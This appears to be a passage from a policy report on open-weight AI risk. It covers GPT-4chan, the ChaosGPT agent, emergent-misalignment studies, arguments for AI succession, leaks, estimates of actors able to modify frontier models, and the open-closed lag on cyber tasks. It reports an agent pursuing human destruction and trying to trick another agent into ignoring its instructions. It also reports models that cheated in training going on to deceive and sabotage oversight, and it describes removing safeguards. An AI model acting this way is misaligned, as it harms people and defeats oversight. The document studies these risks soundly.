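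He then let the model post on the board posing as a human user, first through one bot and later through nine more. Together the ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, roughly 10% of all posts on /pol/ in that time. Some users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was behind them. Empty posts exposed the bots, because real users often posted pictures without text, and the model imitated the lack of text but could not attach a picture.

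Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, along with code for running the model on a server, but did not release the code for the bots. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer described trying the online demonstration four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote in that discussion that the company had debated the model and decided to keep it, provided that Kilcher warned about its faults and visitors could not run it on its page. He thought the model might help researchers study toxic text. After more complaints, Hugging Face hurriedly built a feature that made people request access, and soon afterwards blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov's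 account in The Gradient (2022), and one user had already put the weights on the Internet Archive. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and an employee later said the company should probably have asked him to wait until it had better controls.

Kilcher called the project a prank. He challenged his critics to name an actual harm that people could not also cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words, which is the marginal-risk argument again. Kurenkov replied that releasing the finished model saves would-be harassers from having to train one, and that a few days without a documented harm prove little. Both had a point, since anyone with the skill could have repeated the fine-tuning from public materials, but many people who can write a simple bot could not have trained the model.

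Kilcher also said that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning might have raised the score just by making the answers more random.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. The statement accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to detect such speech. Its main complaint was that Kilcher had posted tens of thousands of hateful messages without saying that a machine wrote them. Neither the signatories nor Hugging Face could retrieve the copies of the model.

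GPT-4chan is an early case of someone training harmful behaviour into public weights, since it produced abuse that nobody had asked for. But it had no goal and only continued a thread the way a /pol/ user might, while Kilcher's separate program posted the results.

### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous YouTube channel posted a video of an AI agent ordered to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that has a language model divide a goal into smaller tasks, search the web and save notes for later steps. ChaosGPT used OpenAI's model through the company's official programming interface, according to Know Your Meme.

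The user set ChaosGPT to run without stopping for approval. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It then started a second agent, based on GPT-3.5, to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT generated a plan to trick the second agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching Google. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that the total effect was two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers. The video of the run got over 119,000 views in a week.

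The model was following a harmful order. Nobody had changed its weights, and it would have followed a harmless request, such as planning a birthday party, in the same way. Its failure shows how weak agents were in April 2023 but is little evidence of what would happen if someone gave a current model the same order. Destroying humanity would be far harder than the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 once completed, but a modern agent would get further than posting two tweets.

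Every step of ChaosGPT's planning ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have read the requests, closed the user's account or trained the model to refuse such goals. The user might have opened another account, which OpenAI would then have had to find. If the user had connected Auto-GPT to downloaded weights, the model's developer could have done none of this. Google could still have blocked the searches, and Twitter could have suspended the account. Companies can restrict an agent that needs their services, but they see only part of what it is doing.

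### Hostile answers from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Although nothing in the training asked for hostility, the model afterwards sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment". A control copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on secure code, did not become hostile.

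*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance.

OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When asked for ways to make money fast, a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers to similar questions showed no such change. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as hostile as the ordinary one, so the effect isn't simply a loss of safeguards.

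OpenAI can inspect the data customers use to fine-tune GPT-4o, but nobody can do this for open-weight models, so it matters whether fine-tuning has the same effect on them. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more hostile both times. When the DeepSeek copies were asked to complete a sentence about what they would do after a betrayal, the one trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse, though the advice resembles some of the test questions.

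In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. In the table, a shift of 0 means that training made the model no worse, and 1 means that it became as bad as the test could measure. Each shift is an average over eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, toxic content and hostility to humans.

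| Model | Overall shift | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
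| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Control copies, trained on the same prompts with good answers, barely changed. The two newest models were the least affected, but this may not mean that newer models are harder to corrupt. Gemma-4-31B still became more deceptive, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design untouched. Retraining all its weights might produce a different result.

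The two studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with consistent effects only above 200 billion weights. Both could be right, since Domingues and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion weights. Neither study included Kimi K3, which is four times the size of the largest model in either.

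### Why a hostile answer is weak evidence of a hostile goal

To pursue a harmful goal competently, a model has to keep the same goal across conversations, plan towards it, and act on the plan when nobody has asked about it. The usual tests measure whether the model gives written answers that a language model judge rates as malicious, which is much easier to do.

Those ratings are unreliable. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design produced misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and training on crude toilet humour did so 4.5% of the time. A rate of 6% after training on insecure code is less alarming if harmless material can produce about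 the same rate, although the studies used different models and questions.

The answers also read like fiction. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that increased after the harmful training. The most influential one was also active on text by morally dubious characters, and artificially strengthening it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several others were linked to sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open-weight models to web pages with stories about villains and domination. A villain would give bad advice, so training on bad advice apparently makes the model imitate villains in general.

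A model that imitates villains in general has no particular plan. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists goals that models gave after training on wrong answers to trivia questions. They included taking over the world, collecting all data and destroying all digital records, and the last two are incompatible. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko gave Qwen models descriptions of a safe AI and a dangerous AI and asked which they resembled. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice nearly always chose the dangerous one. Those trained on insecure code or bad legal advice always chose the safe one, though they also gave many harmful answers.

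Details of the training can greatly reduce the hostility. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in an open 32-billion-parameter model, the share of misaligned answers, among coherent ones in ordinary prose, fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the adapter grew. The model still learned to write insecure code. With more capacity to learn that narrow task, it evidently became less hostile in general.

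Other evidence suggests that emergent misalignment goes deeper than acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal numbers whether it treats a statement as true. Training a model to play a character barely changed the probes' readings, but emergent misalignment changed them considerably. Models have also taken harmful actions. In an Anthropic experiment reported by The Decoder, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to deceive and sabotage. OpenAI's researchers saw more deception and sabotage of oversight in a model trained to cheat at programming. That model scored 0% on their main set of questions, so a questionnaire can miss a harmful model as well as overstate the danger of a harmless one.

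Most of these experiments studied models that became hostile by accident, but a person who wanted a hostile model would train it deliberately. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they turned hostile, so a careful developer can stop early and keep an average of 93% of the new skill, while a malicious one can keep training. The malicious developer could also train directly on examples of an agent pursuing a chosen goal, which might give more consistent results than 6,000 pieces of bad code. The difficulty would be keeping the model competent. Coherence fell in all eight of Domingues and colleagues' models, by more than ten points in six of them, and an agent that is incoherent in a quarter of its answers will not complete a long attack.

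Repair also takes little data. Wang and colleagues brought a hostile GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code. When weights are public, though, a repair reaches only the copies whose holders choose to apply it.

### People who would welcome a successor

Few people want to destroy humanity for its own sake. A larger and more respectable group expects AI to take over from humanity and thinks this could be good. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, set out this view in his 2023 talk *AI Succession*. He later gave the argument in four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single authority that could hold everyone back; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources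 and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. He compares AIs to children whose parents can be proud of their achievements, and he sees no good reason to keep greater beings subservient. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar case in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, inheriting its culture but not its genes.

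Neither of them calls this harmful. They dispute that a future run by AI would be a loss, much as most people do not regard being replaced by their grandchildren as a tragedy. Critics can answer that parents choose to have children, whereas most people alive have not agreed to be succeeded by AI, and that a more intelligent successor may not care about anything humans value. Sutton's argument also depends on every one of its steps. If governments could agree on limits, as they have for some weapons, succession would be a choice, and its supporters would have to defend choosing it.

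Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity through ordinary research and competition, without anyone having to attack people or tamper with a published model. His views are therefore no evidence that he or people who agree with him would do either. They do show that a person could favour humanity's replacement out of idealism, without hating people. If such a person tried to hasten it, a vote among holders of the weights would not restrain him, because he disagrees with the others about the goal.

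No publicly known case involves someone modifying released weights to replace humanity with AI. Kilcher wanted a provocative experiment and an audience. The anonymous user behind ChaosGPT did tell an AI to destroy humanity, but used a hosted model and posted the result as a video.

The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. The researchers who counted altered models on Hugging Face searched for labels such as "uncensored" and did not ask the makers about their motives. Even if they had interviewed a random sample of 1,055 people able to alter a model, the number of accounts 10a Labs identified, and found nobody who intended to give one harmful aims, the true share could still be as high as one in 350 at 95% confidence. That would be more than 280 people in a population of 100,000. The real number may well be zero, but a sample of that size could not establish it, and someone with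 such a plan would have good reason to lie to an interviewer or never publish the model.

Public models were also too weak for most of this period for the attempt to be worthwhile. Someone with this aim in 2023 could have downloaded LLaMA and achieved about as much as ChaosGPT. The record since Kimi K3's release covers barely four months, which is too short to show whether more capable weights will attract people who had no use for the earlier ones.

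## What the cases share, and how many actors can modify a frontier-level model

Students, a YouTuber, companies, a research team and two leakers made model weights public between 2019 and 2026. The table compares nine of these releases. For the two Kimi models, the distance from the frontier is the lag that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured on the day the weights came out.

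| Model | Who published it | Whose agreement was missing | Attempted recall | Distance from the frontier | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | Two students who rebuilt GPT-2 | OpenAI's, though they did not need it | None | Slightly behind GPT-2 | Home computer |
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Yannic Kilcher | None required | Hugging Face blocked downloads | Far behind | One graphics card |
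| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Runway | Stability AI's, though Runway may not have needed it | Stability's request, soon withdrawn; Runway's own deletion in 2024 | Small advance on the public version 1.4 | Home graphics card |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Unknown leaker | Meta's | Takedown notices | Largest size close to Google's PaLM, well behind OpenAI's best | Laptop for the smallest, data-centre processor for the largest |
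| Miqu, January 2024 | Employee of a Mistral customer | Mistral's | None | Behind GPT-4 | Two home graphics cards for the smallest file |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft research team | Microsoft's | Deletion within hours | Slightly behind a five-month-old GPT-4 | One data-centre processor, if compressed |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI | None required | None | Close to OpenAI's o4-mini | One data-centre processor |
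| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot | None required | None | 95 days | Server with eight of the newest processors |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Moonshot | None required | None | 64 days | Same as K3 |

Copies of four of these models stayed in circulation after attempts to withdraw them. Acting quickly did not help much. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours and Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 after 22 months, but other people had already saved copies of both.

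This sample is biased because people wanted all of these models. If a company accidentally published a model that few people wanted and deleted it the next morning, perhaps nobody would have kept a copy or written about it. Recalls may therefore work sometimes, but they are least likely to work for a model that is strong or notorious enough to worry about.

The cases have little else in common. Some of the publishers broke an agreement, some forgot a rule, and others owned the model. The biggest change was in the hardware the models need. At two bytes per weight, OpenGPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes, while K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, roughly 500 times as much.

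### What leaks added, compared with deliberate releases

Leaks have contributed much less than deliberate releases to what people can download today. The LLaMA leak gave the public that class of model about four and a half months before Meta published Llama 2. Miqu was among the best downloadable models of January 2024, but by July Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts only 71 days behind the frontier. Developers also deliberately published the other major releases he lists: DeepSeek-R1 (130 days behind), Kimi K3 (95) and Amazon's Ergo (175). Anyone who wanted a strong model to modify in December 2026 would start with a recent release rather than a leaked file from 2023.

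If someone leaked the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest hosted model on Raschka's index in early December, the lag would immediately fall to zero. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so a leak of such a model from inside a laboratory could give the public a stronger model than paying customers can use.

Theft is a different danger from a public leak. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) predicts that competitors, states and major terrorist groups will try to steal weights. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, so the theft would add one capable actor instead of the many thousands a public leak would add. Better security reduces both dangers, but it does not stop a developer from choosing to publish its weights.

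### Three grades of change

How many actors can modify a frontier-level model depends on what they want to change. Removing safeguards is the easiest change, and a small adapter is probably enough to do it.

Training a model to pursue new aims is harder, because the modified model has to keep one goal through long tasks and stay competent. An adapter might still be enough to do this.

Extending the model's abilities beyond those it had at release is even harder. It may require retraining all the weights. For K3, renting the processors to do this would cost $0.5 million to $0.8 million a month, not including engineers' pay.

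*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money and infrastructure determine whether an actor can get the hardware, and the other four largely determine whether the actor can use it. The taxonomy leaves out motive, so an analyst can estimate how many actors are able to modify a model before estimating how many would want to.

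The next table does this for K3.1 Pro as of December 2026. An actor may be one person or a group working together. All the ranges are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and no survey supports them.

| Step | Removing safeguards | Training in new aims | Extending abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors who can get a copy and know what to do with it | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 10 million |
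| Share who can get the hardware | 10% to 50% | 10% to 50% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Share of those with the skill | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 2% to 5% |
| **Actors able to make the change** | **1,000 to 500,000** | **100 to 50,000** | **20 to 2,500** |

Almost anyone can get a copy of the weights, since downloading them takes only a fast connection and enough storage. For the two easier changes, the hardware share is the fraction of people who could spend a few hundred to a few thousand dollars on rented servers. For extending abilities, it is the fraction who could spend at least half a million dollars. The skill share in that column is fairly high because an actor who can spend that much on computing is usually a company with engineers.

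The lowest figure for removing safeguards is close to the number of accounts that 10a Labs found publishing altered models (1,055), though most of those models were hundreds of times smaller. The lowest figure for extending abilities is probably too low, given how many companies already sell fine-tuning or train large models of their own.

### From ability to at least one attempt

Motive is the hardest step to quantify. This estimate assumes that between one in a million and one in 10,000 of these actors wants to cause huge harm and would act on it. Even the higher figure is far below one in 350, the lowest rate that interviews with 1,055 modifiers could rule out. The formula for the unilateralist's curse then gives the chance that at least one actor proceeds.

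In the next table, the low case uses all the low assumptions and the high case uses all the high ones. The middle case uses the geometric mean of each range, which is the same factor above the low end as it is below the high end.

| Change | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | 0.1% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| Training in new aims | 0.01% | 2% | 99% |
| Extending abilities | 0.002% | 0.2% | 22% |

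The estimates range from nearly zero to nearly certain, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but varying one assumption at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the middle case for training in new aims, moving the hardware share from its low end to its high end raises the estimate from 1% to 5%. Doing the same with either the skill share or the size of the starting pool raises it from 0.7% to 7%. Motive raises it from 0.2% to 20%, so better information about motive would narrow the estimate most.

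In the middle case, about 22,000 actors could make the easiest change, removing the safeguards, and about 220 could make the hardest, extending the model's abilities. The whole hundredfold difference comes from the cost of hardware, because the assumed skill shares have the same geometric mean in both columns.

The estimate for ordinary crime is less uncertain. If one actor in 1,000 wanted to use the model for fraud or ransomware, that would be about 22 of the 22,000, and at least one attempt would be practically certain. To succeed, though, a ransomware gang would still have to break into a network and collect the money, and someone who wanted to build a weapon would still need materials and a laboratory.

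The estimate also assumes that each actor has to make the change alone. Once someone publishes an altered copy, others no longer need the skill to make one. In the low case, 100,000 actors could then run K3.1 Pro without its safeguards, and the chance that at least one intends large-scale harm rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Services that host altered models also remove the need for hardware. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes one such service, the start-up Abliteration. If a service like this offered K3.1 Pro to everyone in the starting pool of one million, the low-case chance would be 63%, unless the service noticed and refused customers who intended such harm.

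Publication also makes cost less of a barrier to extending a model's abilities because, as METR noted of gpt-oss, a company with ordinary aims may publish what it has paid to train. The few hundred actors able to do such work therefore matter mainly for what they publish, since someone with a harmful purpose can obtain the result even if most of them have no such purpose.

### Cheaper computing

These numbers will change as computing gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on computing. Hardware turns money into operations, and training methods turn operations into performance. In their notation,

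performance = f_a(f_h(investment)),

where f_h describes the hardware and f_a the methods. Both functions improve over time, with two effects. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, which they call the access effect, and a fixed amount of money buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations per dollar on AI processors doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed to train an image classifier about every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of training such a classifier about every six and a half months. Over four years, the cost would fall by a factor of about 160, from $1,000 to about $6. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

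Cheaper computing doesn't by itself let small actors catch up. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. A company with $12.5 million can afford it in three years, and a group with $100,000 can afford it in about ten years. But a leader who still spends $100 million after three years gets a model that would cost $800 million today. Leaders have also been raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

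Computing power is also concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which should make large servers easier to rent unless demand grows faster.

Anyone who uses published weights avoids the cost of the original training but still has to pay to run or retrain the model. If hardware alone improves at the two-year rate, a month of fully retraining K3 will cost about $130,000 to $200,000 in four years. If training methods also improve as quickly as they did for image classifiers, it will cost only $3,000 to $5,000. The second projection is speculative, because progress in training image classifiers from scratch may not carry over to retraining a finished language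 model. But it shows how the cost of retraining, the strongest barrier today, could fall even though the published weights stay the same.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on home graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year. If that pattern continues, someone who cannot afford the server K3 needs in 2026 could run a much smaller but equally capable model in 2027.

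Leaders lose their advantage when an ability reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits. Computers could do this with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model now adds almost nothing. A dangerous ability could have a ceiling too. Once a model can write a convincing phishing email, a stronger model may not write a much more convincing one, and a three-month lead by the best closed model matters little to the victim.

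### How long the lead is

Raschka measures the lag of open-weight models using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. He counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model and the day the latter's weights became public. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

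On cyber tasks the lag is about twice as long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The two figures cover different models as well as different tasks. Barry's analysis came out before the weights of K3.1 Pro did. Moonshot had also left material about cyberattacks out of that model's training, so its high general score may overstate how far it has caught up at hacking. Open-weight models can be almost level with closed ones on some subjects and well behind on others, and a general index doesn't show these differences because it averages across subjects. In one of Epoch AI's tests, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

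Even measures of the same kind of ability vary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026, and a score gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis's two indexes give slightly different results. K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.1 by 55 to 53 on the one Willison quoted in October, but on the one Raschka used, Fable 5.1 had already reached K3.1 Pro's level two months before.

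The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that analyses 17 tests, estimates a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which can raise a model's score without making it equally good at new problems. This may inflate the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones, although the two sets of tests also cover different skills.

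The most useful figure for judging risk is the lag on the dangerous task itself, measured on questions the model has not seen. The lag of six to seven months for cyber is therefore more relevant than Raschka's three months, at least until someone tests K3.1 Pro and its modified copies in the same way. No comparable figure is available for biology in late 2026.

### Whether the lead gives enough time

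Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found the lag somewhat reassuring. In August 2026 he argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that closed models were about six months ahead of the best open-weight one and would probably stay ahead. If developers could keep their closed models under control, there would be six months to warn people and prepare for a dangerous open-weight equivalent. Even after that, he expected defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

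Alexander also thought that open weights had turned out less frightening than he expected in 2016. He had imagined that anyone with a copy of an advanced AI could become "their own frontier lab", whereas someone with a copy of a current model "can use it but not improve upon it". He accepts that anyone can retrain a public model to hack, so his claim covers extending a model's abilities but not removing its safeguards or changing its aims.

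Critics reply that techniques invented after a public model's release can draw new abilities from its weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before anyone outside the leading laboratories knew how to train a model to reason through a problem at length. By February 2025, developers could cheaply teach such a model to do this with a public set of only 1,000 worked solutions. A test in July 2024 could not have measured that ability, and by February Meta could not recall the weights.

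Developments since then support the reply. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. For example, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. The initial training is the most expensive part, and a downloader gets it for free. Feng and Bertoncini's company showed that outsiders can improve K3 too. Alexander's statement is therefore too strong if it means outsiders can't improve a model at all.

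The claim holds up better if it means that they can't overtake the leading developers. Moonshot built K3 and knew it well. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company reworked its training software so that extra computing kept producing gains. An outsider with the weights would have to solve that problem again. Leading developers also keep their best methods private. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

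New open-weight releases have also made it less worthwhile to improve old ones. By the time people could teach Llama 3.1 to reason, DeepSeek had published R1, which could already reason and was cheaper to run. The critics' argument would matter more if releases stopped. If governments agreed in 2027 to ban the publication of stronger weights, K3.1 Pro, or whatever model came last, would become the starting point for everyone who wanted to break the rules, and each technique that became public would make it somewhat more capable. A ban would therefore slow the growth of publicly available capability but not stop it.

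For Alexander's argument to hold, developers also have to notice a dangerous ability in their closed models and tell the public about it, and defenders have to use the lead to finish their work before an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic tried this with Mythos in the spring of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, came out in August. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but the 10,000 flaws are good evidence that a lead of a few months can be useful.

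After a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair and users have to install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from these repairs and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal passwords. So when defenders use their lead to publish thousands of repairs, attackers can use those repairs to find the flaws, and the lead protects only the people whose software updates in time.

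Specialists disagreed. In June, Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Later measurements by AISI and Barry suggest that his claim was premature, since closed models still led by several months. In October, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cited a report that emergency security teams were under strain and took this as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but strained teams have less capacity for the next wave, and it is unclear how many of the October flaws were found with open-weight models.

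Biological attacks could be harder to defend against than software attacks, partly because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a software fix. Pilz and colleagues also warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Alexander expects a small disaster to come before a large one and prompt governments to act. He thinks AI would make a biological attack twice as deadly before making it a thousand times as deadly, and that the first few deaths would bring a ban. But the ban would apply only to new releases, and the model used in the attack would stay in circulation. He also concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so nobody may attempt one while the available models are only slightly dangerous.
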